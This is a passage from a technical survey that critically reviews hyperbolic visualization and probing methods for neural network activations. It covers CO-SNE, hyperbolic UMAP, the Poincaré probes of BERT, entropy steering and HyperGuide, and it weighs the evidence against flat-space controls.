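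*CO-SNE*'s observation about repulsion can still be right, because it concerns the start of the optimization, when all points are close together. The t kernel is then almost constant across the picture. If a point has one neighbour at distance 0.1 and another at distance 1, the t kernel makes the nearer one only twice as similar, while the Cauchy kernel makes it 50 times as similar. The Cauchy kernel therefore pushes much harder on a dissimilar point that happens to start nearby. Xia's result concerns the end of runs lasting thousands of steps, by which time the t kernel's long range has spread the points far apart.

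The two findings are therefore compatible, and both favour a kernel with a shorter range. They still differ in that HT-SNE, the version with the t kernel in the CO-SNE experiments, stayed clumped instead of spreading to the rim. Those runs used 100 hyperbolic points, while Xia used 10,000 points from each dataset and flat input distances. The missing factor in CO-SNE's printed gradient may also have contributed to the difference. No one appears to have run both versions on the same data.

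### The norm loss

The similarity loss C depends only on distances, so it cannot determine which point belongs at the centre. CO-SNE adds a second loss that does:

H = (1/m) Σᵢ (|xᵢ|² − |yᵢ|²)²,

where m is the number of points. H is zero when every point in the picture is as far from the centre as its feature is in the high-dimensional ball. The total loss is λ₁C + λ₂H, usually with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.01. The optimizer uses C alone for the first 500 steps and then adds H, because points are hard to move once they approach the rim.

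The norm loss makes the picture depend on the input's position as well as its shape. If an isometry moved a leaf of an embedded tree to the centre, C would stay the same, but CO-SNE would draw the leaf in the middle and the root further out.

CO-SNE therefore copies the radial order in its pictures from the input. This order is evidence about the norms that the network assigned, which a histogram would also show. Guo and colleagues confirmed this with an ablation. With λ₂ = 0, the picture kept the similarities but lost the hierarchy, and with λ₁ = 0, it kept the approximate norms but lost the similarities. CO-SNE itself determines which points to place near each other at a given radius.

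CO-SNE also preserves hyperbolic radius only roughly at the deep levels of a hierarchy, because H compares Euclidean norms, which hardly differ near the rim. Drawing a feature of hyperbolic radius 4 at radius 1 adds about 0.51 to the sum in H, while the same three-unit error from radius 8 to radius 5 adds only 0.0006. The loss therefore reliably separates the centre from the outside but does much less to keep the outer levels in order.

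### How CO-SNE was tested

| Data | Input to the map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Five synthetic clusters | 100 points, 5 dimensions | PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, HoroPCA, HT-SNE |
| Mouse blood cells | 532 cells, 20 principal components | HoroPCA |
| WordNet mammals | Poincaré embeddings, 5 or 10 dimensions | HoroPCA, and t-SNE for 5 dimensions |
| MNIST, hyperbolic classifier | 1,000 images, 64 dimensions | HoroPCA |
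| MNIST, hyperbolic autoencoder | 1,000 images, 5 dimensions | HoroPCA |

Guo and colleagues compared CO-SNE with PCA and UMAP only on synthetic clusters, and judged the results by eye. Two of the five clusters had means at 0.9, and the other three at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. CO-SNE gave the clearest picture of both the clusters and their distances from the centre. However, the three inner means are less than 0.5 apart in hyperbolic distance, and each cluster has a variance of 1, so these three clusters overlap heavily in the data. Much of CO-SNE's success is in plotting the other two further out, which its norm loss directly requires.

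PCA, t-SNE and UMAP were also at a disadvantage because they treated the coordinates of the Poincaré ball as Euclidean vectors. Debian's copy of UMAP's *distances.py* includes a function for distances in the Poincaré ball. A fairer test would give t-SNE and UMAP the same hyperbolic input distances as CO-SNE, and would show how much CO-SNE gains from its kernel and norm loss.

The only numerical result comes from the MNIST classifier, a network trained to recognize handwritten digits from hyperbolic features. Guo and colleagues reduced its features to two dimensions and trained a new hyperbolic classifier on the frozen two-dimensional features. Accuracy was 61.2 per cent with CO-SNE and 30.2 per cent with HoroPCA, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. CO-SNE separates the classes much better than HoroPCA, as expected of a method that preserves neighbours. The "clear hierarchical structure"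 that Guo and colleagues see in the picture is harder to interpret, since the ten digits have no agreed hierarchy. The network also clipped its features to a length of 1 before mapping them into the ball. With the usual exponential map, all features at this limit would have a hyperbolic radius of exactly 2, and the norm loss would place them on one ring.

For the mammal embeddings, CO-SNE placed "feline" and "canine" close to "carnivore", and HoroPCA did not. These embeddings came from the taxonomy's links, so the comparison tests whether each method preserves a known tree. There was no known tree to check the autoencoder's features against. Guo and colleagues report clusters and a hierarchy that HoroPCA distorts, again judging by eye.

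The blood cells are the closest case to ordinary activations, because they start as Euclidean vectors. Guo and colleagues kept 20 principal components and scaled the vectors to fit inside the ball. The choice of scale strongly affects the relative hyperbolic radii. If the longest vector is scaled to length 0.9, its hyperbolic radius is 3 times that of a vector half as long, but at 0.999 it is 7 times. The norm loss then copies these radii into the picture. They reflect each cell's distance from the origin of its coordinates, which may be unrelated to development.

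*Hyp-UML* (2023), a later paper on image retrieval, visualizes hyperbolic image features by reducing them from 128 dimensions to 32 with HoroPCA and then to two with CO-SNE. It describes the result as hierarchical because the points lie at different distances from the rim, though any features with unequal norms would produce that pattern. HoroPCA can also change the norms before CO-SNE copies them, particularly if the data are first recentred on their mean, as Chami and colleagues did in their experiments.

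### UMAP's neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, present a method that, like Poincaré maps, starts from a graph of nearest neighbours. Each item i gets links to its k nearest neighbours, with weights

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The closest neighbour therefore always has weight 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the weights from item i add up to log₂ k. The graph is called fuzzy because a weight between 0 and 1 expresses how strongly a link belongs to it.

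The link from one item to another may have a different weight than the link back. UMAP combines the two weights, a and b, into a single weight, a + b − ab. If the weights were independent probabilities, this would be the probability that at least one of the two links exists.

For the four leaves of the animal tree with k = 3, dog is at distance 2 from cat, its nearest neighbor, and distance 4 from eagle and owl. Cat therefore has weight 1. The three weights must add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, which leaves 0.29 each for eagle and owl. Combining the dog-to-eagle and eagle-to-dog weights gives a link of weight 0.50. UMAP makes siblings twice as similar as other pairs, compared with 6.8 times for t-SNE at a perplexity of 2.

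In the picture, two points at distance d have the similarity v = 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ). Here a and b are constants that UMAP fits to a minimum spacing chosen by the user, and a = b = 1 gives the t kernel. The optimizer minimizes the cross-entropy between the weights w and the similarities v:

Σ [w ln(w/v) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − v))].

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. For an unlinked pair, the second term equals −ln(1 − v), which is 0.69 at v = 0.5 and 0.01 at v = 0.01. Once two unlinked points are well separated, moving them further apart hardly changes the loss, so UMAP determines long distances only loosely.

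To save time, the algorithm samples links in proportion to their weights instead of computing the whole sum. It pulls each sampled pair together and pushes one of the two points away from a few randomly chosen others.

Small values of k can make random variation look like structure. McInnes and colleagues found this with points sampled uniformly from a cube, which have no clusters or branches. Their output space was flat, so a picture can be misleading even without hyperbolic geometry.

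### UMAP on the hyperboloid

The software's tutorial, UMAP's *Embedding to non-Euclidean spaces*, treats hyperbolic output as a bonus example. Working directly in the Poincaré disk is difficult because a gradient step can carry a point past the rim, where distances are undefined. UMAP therefore lets two coordinates x and y take any value and calculates the third from them, which always gives a point on the hyperboloid:

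z = √(1 + x² + y²).

The rest uses the standard formulas for the hyperboloid. The distance between two points is the arcosh of their Lorentz product, and after the optimization, dividing x and y by 1 + z gives each point's position in the disk. For example, a point with x = 3 and y = 0 has z = 3.16 and a hyperbolic radius of 1.82, and is drawn 0.72 from the centre. With x = 100, the radius is 5.30 and the point is drawn 0.990 from the centre.

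No step can leave the space, but equal steps in x and y cover unequal hyperbolic distances. At radius r, a step straight outwards covers a hyperbolic distance of only 1/cosh r times its length in x and y. The function for this distance in Debian's *distances.py* returns the ordinary gradient, without an inverse metric to correct for this. The gradient of an outward pull also shrinks by the same factor, so if the optimizer uses it uncorrected, a point at radius 3 moves about 100 times less than it should. The minimum of the loss is unaffected, but points may stop short of it. Xia found the opposite fault in the program for hyperbolic t-SNE, where steps near the rim were too long.

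The option changes only the output, so by default UMAP still compares the inputs by straight-line distance. UMAP also has no term like CO-SNE's norm loss, so the centre of the picture need not correspond to the origin of the network's hyperbolic space.

The tutorial plots a small set of handwritten digits, coloured by class, but gives no score and has no known hierarchy to compare the plot against. *Embedding to non-euclidean spaces with MAP*, a tutorial for another package, TopOMetry, offers both hyperboloid and Poincaré output. No published study appears to measure how well hyperbolic UMAP reproduces known distances or trees, so the method is known mainly as a software option.

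### Hyperbolic vision transformers

Ermolov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers*, trained networks to find images of the same class. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Here a linear layer reduced its output to 128 dimensions, and the exponential map sent the result into a Poincaré ball. For two images i and j of the same class, the loss is

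−ln [exp(−d(zᵢ,zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−d(zᵢ,zₖ)/τ)],

where z is an image's position in the ball, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. Minimizing it brings images of the same class together and pushes other images away.

The published figure uses UMAP with the hyperboloid metric to plot embeddings of car photographs. The training images, from 98 car models, form separate clusters near the rim. Some of the test images, from 98 other models, also form clusters, while others mix near the centre. Ermolov and colleagues interpret this mixing as a possible sign of hierarchical relationships.

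The loss explicitly rewarded forming the training clusters, but neither the loss nor the labels specified a hierarchy among car models. The loss also didn't specify the groups by colour, pose and shape that Ermolov and colleagues see among the cars. Those groups could reflect hierarchy, but ordinary visual similarity would also explain them. Images near the centre may simply be hard to assign to a cluster, rather than being parents of the images further out.

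Their radial position is even harder to interpret, because the network's features were never near the rim. Ermolov and colleagues clipped the features to a length of 2.3 and used a curvature setting of 0.1, which keeps every feature within 62 per cent of the ball's radius. The clusters therefore appear near the rim of the figure because of UMAP's layout, whereas in a CO-SNE plot their radial position would reflect the features' norms.

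The retrieval scores show that the hyperbolic features were useful. On the cars, the nearest neighbour had the correct class for 86.0 per cent of test images, compared with 81.9 per cent for a version whose features lay on a sphere. A sphere fixes the length of every feature, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative curvature. In a test on clothing images that varied the curvature directly, accuracy was 92.6 per cent at settings of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and fell to 89.2 per cent at 1.0. At 0.01, if the clipping length stayed the same, the largest circle available to the features has a circumference only 4 per cent longer than in flat space, so the network evidently didn't need much curvature to do well.

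### Hyperbolic early-exit networks

*More Than A Shortcut* (Bhosale, Frăteanu et al., 2025) presents early-exit networks trained to recognize sounds on devices with little computing power. These networks have classifiers at several depths, so they can classify easy inputs without running every layer. In one version, the exits follow layers 1, 3 and 12. Each exit maps its features onto a hyperboloid.

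The training loss combines classification errors with an entailment loss for consecutive exits. For a sound with position hᵢ at one exit and hᵢ₊₁ at the next, the entailment loss is

max(0, ext(hᵢ,hᵢ₊₁) − aper(hᵢ)).

Here aper is the half-width of a cone that starts at hᵢ and opens away from the centre, and ext is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction of hᵢ₊₁. The loss is zero if hᵢ₊₁ lies inside the cone. The cone narrows as hᵢ moves outwards, so the later exit can change the result less.

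This loss implies a radial order. If the cone's half-width is less than 90 degrees and hᵢ₊₁ lies inside the cone, the triangle formed by the centre, hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁ has an obtuse angle at hᵢ. The side opposite that angle is the longest, so the later exit, at hᵢ₊₁, must be further from the centre than hᵢ.

The UMAP picture on the Poincaré disk has this order, with the first exit in the middle, the second around it and the last near the rim. Bhosale and colleagues call the radial structure a direct result of the entailment objective. As with the H²EM picture, this is evidence only that the training largely succeeded. The hyperbolic drawing was not needed to see the order, because a separate plot of the features' norms shows it more directly, and a flat t-SNE picture also shows it, with the first exit forming a core.

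At a given exit, the radius also helped to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, although the entailment loss does not train for this. Bhosale and colleagues used the radius to decide when to stop, comparing each sound's norm with the typical norms of correct and incorrect answers for the predicted class. Overall accuracy rose from 83.4 per cent, when every sound went through the whole network, to 87.8 per cent, with 36 per cent less computation. A simpler rule that ignored the class reached only 74.0 per cent. Classification training may explain part of the link between radius and correctness, because moving a feature further from the boundary between classes also makes the classifier more confident.

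Bhosale and colleagues also examined an ordinary pretrained audio network to justify using hyperbolic space. Their relative four-point delta, which is scaled by the largest distance in the data, was between 0.23 and 0.30 within single layers and about 0.15 when they compared the final layer with an earlier one. They interpret the lower value as evidence of a hierarchy across depth. However, if two layers occupy separate regions, the gap between them increases the largest distance and lowers the relative delta even if the data has no tree structure.

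The grouping of sounds at the early exits is the best candidate for structure that the training objective did not specify. Bhosale and colleagues selected sound classes from five broad categories, including speech, ringing and engines, and divided the features of these sounds into five clusters without using the labels. At the first exit, one cluster contained mostly speech and singing, another almost only bells and chimes, and a third many of the engine sounds. The loss used the individual classes but not the broad categories. The grouping may still come from acoustic similarity. Clustering the features of the flat early-exit network in the same way would show whether hyperbolic training contributed to it.

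## Hyperbolic probes of language models

Unlike the networks in the previous section, the language models studied with hyperbolic probes were not trained to produce hyperbolic features. The approach began as a variation on a flat probe for sentence structure, and researchers still judge it mainly by comparing it with a flat probe.

### The structural probe

A dependency tree describes the grammar of a sentence by attaching every word except the root to the word it depends on. In "it was a pretty wild day", the root is "day". The words "it", "was", "a" and "wild" depend on "day", and "pretty" depends on "wild". "Pretty" is therefore two links from "day" and three links from "it".

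Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether such trees are present in the activations of ELMo and BERT, two early language models that give a word a different activation in each sentence. For words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the structural probe multiplies both by a matrix B and takes the squared straight-line distance between the results:

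|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|².

Training adjusts B until this number is as close as possible to T(i,j), the number of links between the two words in the tree. For a sentence of t words, the loss is

(1/t²) Σᵢⱼ | T(i,j) − |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² |.

A second matrix, B, does the same for depth, so that |Bhᵢ|² matches the number of links from word i to the root. Squaring matters because squared distances in a flat space with enough dimensions can reproduce the distances in any tree exactly, while plain distances cannot.

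To turn the predicted distances into a tree, one links all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the method with pictures of these trees, which approximate parses drawn by people. The usual score is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) lists flat-probe scores of 79.8 per cent on layer 7 of the smaller BERT model and 82.5 per cent on layer 15 of the larger one. The score is 26.8 per cent on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the geometry of these models implicitly contains whole syntax trees.

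### The Poincaré probe

Chen and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown this geometry to be flat. Their Poincaré probe keeps the squared distances but measures them in the Poincaré ball. An activation h goes through three maps:

1. The matrix P reduces the activation, which has 768 coordinates in the smaller BERT, to a vector v = Ph with 64 coordinates.
2. The exponential map from the centre, exp₀, sends v to a point inside the ball.
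3. The matrix Q, with 64 rows and 64 columns, acts on that point through the hyperbolic counterpart of matrix multiplication, which gives the final position q.

Training then minimizes one of two losses, where D(i) is the depth of word i and d is hyperbolic distance:

distance loss = (1/t²) Σᵢⱼ | T(i,j) − d(qᵢ,qⱼ)² |,

depth loss = (1/t) Σᵢ | D(i) − d(qᵢ,0)² |.

The hyperbolic multiplication in step 3 maps the point back to the flat vector v, multiplies it by Q and applies the exponential map again. The whole probe is therefore q = exp₀(QPh), which applies a single matrix, QP, and then the exponential map. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Q is redundant in theory and say they keep it mainly for numerical stability.

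They trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-checked parses, and compared it with the flat structural probe. Two of the inputs are controls with little or no syntax: ELMo's lowest layer and LINEAR, which encodes only word order.

| Input | Links recovered, flat | Links recovered, Poincaré | Root word found, flat | Root word found, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
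| ELMo, lowest layer (control) | 26.8% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| LINEAR (control) | 48.9% | 45.7% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

On every input with contextual activations, the Poincaré probe recovered 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more links. Both probes scored highest in BERT's middle layers, so the conclusion about where BERT encodes syntax does not depend on the choice of geometry. Neither probe improved much beyond 64 dimensions, and the Poincaré probe's advantage was largest when both had few dimensions.

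The Poincaré probe also did better on longer sentences, whose trees tend to be deeper. Its predicted links were closer to the true lengths, counted in words, and it recovered more links of the kinds that usually join distant words. Chen and colleagues infer that flat probes may underestimate how much deep syntax BERT represents, but they note that their results do not establish that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

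### What curvature can explain

The depth scores cannot be evidence for curvature. A point exp₀(v) has hyperbolic radius 2|v|, so the depth loss compares D(i) with 4|QPhᵢ|², which is what a flat probe predicts when B = 2QP. A flat probe of the same size can therefore produce any depths that the 64-dimensional Poincaré probe can. The Poincaré probe's advantage of 1.6 to 3.3 points in finding the root must come from something other than curvature, such as the number of dimensions, the split into two matrices or the optimizer settings.

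Curvature matters for the distance task, but the usual argument for hyperbolic space doesn't apply to it. That argument relies on the direct path between two branches being almost as long as the detour through their common ancestor. Under the squared loss, however, two words that are each one link from the root should be √2 apart, which is about 71 per cent of the detour. In flat space, two directions at right angles give this ratio. In the Poincaré ball, the angle has to be about 82 degrees, which is possible but gives no obvious benefit.

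An experiment that varied the curvature gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues found the highest distance scores at a curvature of about −1, and the scores approached those of the flat probe as the curvature went to zero. Since the rest of the probe stayed the same, this suggests that curvature helped to fit the distances. A flat probe needs a separate direction for every link to reproduce a tree exactly, so with few dimensions it can only approximate the tree. Curvature may reduce the error, which would be consistent with the larger advantage at low dimensions. However, the main table gives no spread over repeated training runs, and the depth scores show that gaps of up to 3 points can arise without any effect of curvature.

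Chen and colleagues also trained a single map on both losses, so that one picture could show distance and depth. With this map, the Poincaré probe recovered 78.2 per cent of links on layer 7 of the smaller BERT, compared with 73.8 per cent for the flat probe. In the picture of "it was a pretty wild day", "day" is at the centre of the disk and the other words surround it according to their depth. The depth loss trains the map to produce this arrangement, so the picture shows only how well the map fits that sentence.

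### Equal capacity, and the risk of building a parser

A probe with enough capacity could learn to parse sentences by itself, and its score would then reflect its own ability instead of the structure of the activations. The Poincaré probe has few parameters. For the smaller BERT, P and Q have 53,248 entries together. A flat probe has 49,152 with 64 dimensions and 589,824 with 768 dimensions, the size Chen and colleagues used for some of their pictures. At equal dimension, the two probes have almost the same number of parameters, and the same effective number because Q adds nothing in theory.

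Probes with the same number of parameters aren't necessarily equally good at fitting a tree, so Chen and colleagues argue from sensitivity, meaning that a good probe should score high where syntax is present and low where it is absent. Their Poincaré probe recovers more links from BERT than the flat probe does, but fewer from both controls, so they conclude that it is no better as a parser. Some of their other results fit this pattern less well. The Poincaré probe finds the root slightly more often on LINEAR, and when both losses are trained together it recovers 45.1 per cent of LINEAR's links, against 43.4 per cent for the flat probe.

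To show what a parser would look like, they put a GRU in front of both probes. This small recurrent network reads the words in order, so it can combine information from different words. It raised the share of links recovered from ELMo's lowest layer from 20.1 to 68.4 per cent for the flat probe and from 19.3 to 74.1 per cent for the Poincaré probe. The ordinary probes transform each word separately, so they evidently cannot combine information in this way.

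However, the same test weakens the claim that the Poincaré probe is no better at producing trees. When both versions can learn to parse, the hyperbolic one scores 5.7 points higher on activations that contain almost no syntax. Its output space may be easier to fit to a tree, wherever the information comes from. The controls could not detect this, because a probe that processes one word at a time gets no information about the rest of the sentence when the activations have no context. A control task that assigns arbitrary labels to the same BERT activations would be a stricter test.

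### Sentiment in the ball

Chen and colleagues used the same maps to look for sentiment in 10,662 sentences from film reviews, each labeled only as positive or negative. They placed one point in the ball for positive sentiment and another for negative. The score for "positive" is the sum of the distances from the sentence's words to the negative point, and the score for "negative" is the sum of their distances to the positive point. The probe predicts the class with the higher score.

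| BERT layer | Position of the two points | Accuracy, flat | Accuracy, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | learned | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| 9 | fixed | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| 10 | learned | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| 10 | fixed | 79.1% | 84.5% |

With learned points, the difference on layer 10 is less than one percentage point, which is within sampling error for a test set of 1,067 sentences. The gap is much larger with fixed points, and Chen and colleagues see this as a strong sign that BERT stores sentiment in a special geometry. But the fixed points are also 4 apart in the ball and only 2 apart in the flat space. By the triangle inequality, a single word can shift the difference between the two scores by at most the distance between the points, so the maximum effect of a word is twice as large in the ball. A fair test would put the flat points 4 apart as well.

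The trained probe also assigns a sentiment to individual words. Its most positive words include "lively", "dazzling" and "wonderful", while the flat probe's list includes "latch", "birth" and "fencing". Changing "this is a good movie" to "this is not a good movie" moves every word closer to the negative point. The probe fails on a double negation. These observations about BERT do not concern tree-like hierarchy, because the words range from negative to positive along a scale and no word is the parent of another.

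### Hyperbolic Entropy Steering

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* introduces Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), which uses a hyperbolic probe to change a model's behavior by editing its activations at the few tokens where the model is most uncertain. The probe is the two-layer network from the first section, trained to order activations by next-token entropy.

The probe first standardizes every coordinate, and it divides the network's output by its typical length before applying the exponential map. This prevents long vectors from all landing at the rim. Training also selects an ideal point on the rim, and the reading for an activation is its Busemann function, the coordinate that HoroPCA uses. If activation i has lower entropy than activation j by more than 0.3 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), the ordering part of the loss is

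max(0, 0.1 + b(zᵢ) − b(zⱼ)),

where z is the position in the ball and b the Busemann function. The loss is zero once the more confident activation reads at least 0.1 lower. A variant uses the distance from the centre instead of b.

On problems held out from training, the Busemann reading ordered 85 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly. This figure is a little optimistic because it counts only pairs whose entropies differ by more than 0.3 nats, and because the same held-out problems were used to choose which version of the probe to keep. Across all held-out activations, the reading's rank correlation with entropy ranged from 0.44 to 0.75.

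HEST does not edit a token if its entropy is below a threshold, which is 1 nat for the model used in development, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely next tokens. Above the threshold, it moves the activation's position a hyperbolic distance of 0.5 along the geodesic towards the ideal point. It then searches for a small change to the original activation that produces this new position, and the model chooses its next token from the edited activation. In a typical solution, HEST edits 0.8 to 3.0 per cent of the tokens.

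The main tests use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 easier word problems. In the table, "fixed" means only the steered model was right, "broken" means only the unsteered model was right, and p is the p-value from a two-sided sign test on these changes.

| Model | Problems | Unsteered | Steered | Fixed / broken | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 74.20% | 76.00% | 16 / 7 | 0.09 |
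| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 84.84% | 85.37% | 23 / 16 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.80% | 52.00% | 17 / 11 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.61% | 84.31% | 18 / 22 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 84.00% | 84.80% | 8 / 4 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 95.38% | 95.60% | 6 / 3 | 0.51 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six settings, by at most 1.8 points, and none of these gains is statistically clear by itself. Across all six, 88 wrong answers became right and 63 right answers became wrong (p = 0.050), but this calculation treats the settings as independent although the three models were tested on the same problems. The step length was also chosen using the smallest model's results on the test problems. The other two models used the same step length, and for them 49 answers became right and 40 became wrong. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about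 40 per cent of the time. On a harder set of olympiad problems, the same settings lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 1.4 points.

### The flat control

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* tests a hyperbolic probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and includes the necessary control, a flat probe. The flat probe uses the same network, data and losses but omits the exponential map. When used for steering, it moves activations by the same typical amount as the hyperbolic one.

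| | Hyperbolic | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly, MATH | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, GSM8K | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Change in accuracy from steering, MATH-500 | +1.80 | −0.80 |
| Change in accuracy from steering, GSM8K | +0.53 | −0.15 |

The flat probe reads entropy from the activations slightly better than the hyperbolic one, so curvature does not help with that task. However, the flat probe is worse for steering, and the gain disappears. Across both sets of problems, the model solved 48 only with the hyperbolic probe and 26 only with the flat one (p = 0.014). *Hesitation Has a Geometry* attributes the difference to the direction of the steering step. In flat space, the probe's reading falls fastest in the same direction everywhere, while in the ball the direction towards the ideal point depends on the position.

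Another control makes this explanation less certain. The researchers steered with a fixed direction, the average difference between confident and uncertain activations, at the same tokens and with steps of about the same size. This direction involves no curvature, yet it also gained 1.80 points on MATH-500, although only 0.08 on GSM8K. Flat steering can therefore match hyperbolic steering on one of the two sets, and the failure of the flat probe may be specific to that probe. Each setting also relied on a single trained probe, so the tests do not show how much the results would vary if the probes were retrained.

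Even a large and reliable gain would only show that the hyperbolic probe is useful for steering. It would not show that the activations form a tree, because the training target is a single number, and numbers can be arranged along a line, which fits equally well into flat and hyperbolic space. This may be why the flat probe orders the pairs just as well. The positions also show little sign of a hierarchy, since confident and uncertain activations differ more in their angle to the ideal point than in their distance from the centre.

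The four-point delta is a more direct test, because it needs no training and no labels. Yang and colleagues compute it layer by layer for the tokens of a prompt, in ten models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The prompts cover mathematics, programming, common sense and factual truth. They wanted to find where the activations are more or less tree-like, which a probe's ability to rank entropies cannot show.

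### HyperGuide and the tree of possible solutions

HEST borrowed the form of its loss from *HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose labels do come from a tree. Each node in the tree is a partly finished solution, and each possible next step leads to a child. *HyperGuide* builds the tree by having a language model continue a problem many times. If two continuations share their first three steps and then run for another two and four steps, their endpoints are 2 + 4 = 6 steps apart in the tree.

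A two-layer network maps the activation of each partial solution into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball. One part of the loss makes the distance from the starting problem grow with the number of steps. If state b is deeper than state a in the same tree, this part is

max(0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1 · (depth of b − depth of a)),

where r is the hyperbolic distance from the position of the original problem. Measuring from the problem itself avoids the difficulty that hyperbolic space has no natural centre. The other part of the loss takes three states and penalizes the map if the two that are closer in the tree are not also closer in the ball.

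Liu and colleagues tested the map on MATH-500 problems that were not in its training data, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained a flat version with the same two losses. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each measure.

| Held-out test | Hyperbolic | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states in the correct order of depth | 94.5% | 87.3% |
| Triplets in the correct order of distance | 88.7% | 78.2% |
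| Triplets across different branches | 82.1% | 69.8% |

This is better evidence for hyperbolic probes than the HEST results, because the labels describe branches as well as depth and the flat version had the same training objective. In the flat version, distance from the original problem stopped growing at larger depths, and branches that split early ended up hardly farther apart than those that split recently. The gap between the two versions is largest on triplets across branches, where a tree needs the most room.

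Some of the success has simpler explanations. The model numbers its steps when it solves these problems, so the depth of a state is written in its text and may be easy to read from the activation. Depth also helps with the triplets, since deeper states on different branches are usually farther apart in the tree. Both versions could use these clues, so they do not explain the gap, but they do make the high scores weaker evidence of how the model represents alternatives. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma et al., 2026) recovers depth and pairwise distance from language models with linear probes.

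The flat version does worse even on depth, which is surprising because depth, like entropy, is a single number for each state, and a flat probe ordered entropies slightly better than a hyperbolic one in the HEST experiments. The results may differ because HyperGuide's map is trained on the depth and branch losses together, and flat space has too little room to satisfy both well. Training the flat version on depth alone would test whether combining the losses is the cause, and giving it more dimensions would test whether the problem is lack of room. The comparison in the table comes from only one training run of each version.

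Both losses require only that distances be in the right order, so an arrangement can score well without being close to a tree metric. The map can also bend the activations, so its success does not show that they were already arranged like a tree.

### From the map to the next step

HyperGuide uses the map to help the model choose its next step. During training, Liu and colleagues sample several next steps from a state and estimate a penalty for continuing from each one. Successful continuations get a penalty equal to their number of steps, and failed ones get a fixed penalty larger than any successful length. A second small network learns to predict the direction in the ball that leads to the next step with the lowest penalty. Another network turns this direction into an artificial token. The language model is fine-tuned to read this token before it writes the step, so it needs no search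 at test time.

The results below are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a few worked examples in the prompt | 70.0% | 22.9% |
| HyperGuide | 77.5 ± 1.4% | 24.4 ± 0.7% |
| HyperGuide in flat space | 74.4 ± 1.5% | 20.0 ± 1.8% |
| HyperGuide without the depth loss | 72.6 ± 1.2% | 21.6 ± 1.9% |
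| HyperGuide without the branch loss | 74.2 ± 1.6% | 22.2 ± 1.4% |

The hyperbolic version scores 3.1 and 4.4 points higher than the flat one. These gaps exceed the spread between runs, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that spread. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly to prefer the lower-cost steps, with no map and no artificial token. In a single run, this reached 74.8 per cent on MATH-500 and 22.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Direct fine-tuning thus produced more than half of the improvement on MATH-500 without any geometry, and the flat map seems to have added nothing further.

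The fine-tuned model uses the direction it receives. When Liu and colleagues replaced the artificial token with one from an unrelated problem, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.4 to 71.4 per cent, close to the 70.2 per cent without any token. Reversing the direction lowered it to 65.2 per cent. These results are weaker evidence about the original model, which had never received such a signal.

### Probes of logical reasoning

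Arnav Raj's short workshop paper, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), compares flat and hyperbolic probes of two language models on logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA dataset. DeepSeek-R1 specializes in long chains of reasoning, and Qwen2.5 is an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The hyperbolic probes worked well at every layer of both models. The flat probes did too, except at the final layer of DeepSeek-R1, where their performance dropped substantially.

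In *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, Raj motivates the experiment with the branching shape of a proof and calls the results more dramatic than expected. A hierarchy in the activations could produce this pattern. However, the hyperbolic probe still succeeds at the final layer, so the information must be there, and the flat probe may fail for reasons unrelated to trees. For instance, activation lengths can change a great deal from layer to layer, and a few unusually long activations could disturb a flat probe more than a hyperbolic one because the exponential map compresses very long vectors. Scaling all activations to the same length before training the flat probe would test this explanation.

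## Whether PCA and linear probes miss hierarchy

Raj's flat probe failed at one layer of one model. Supporters of hyperbolic tools make a broader claim, that flat methods tend to miss hierarchy in a network's activations. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A large tree cannot be drawn in a flat plane without heavy distortion.
2. A hyperbolic plane can hold the same tree with little distortion.
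3. The activations of some networks contain such trees.

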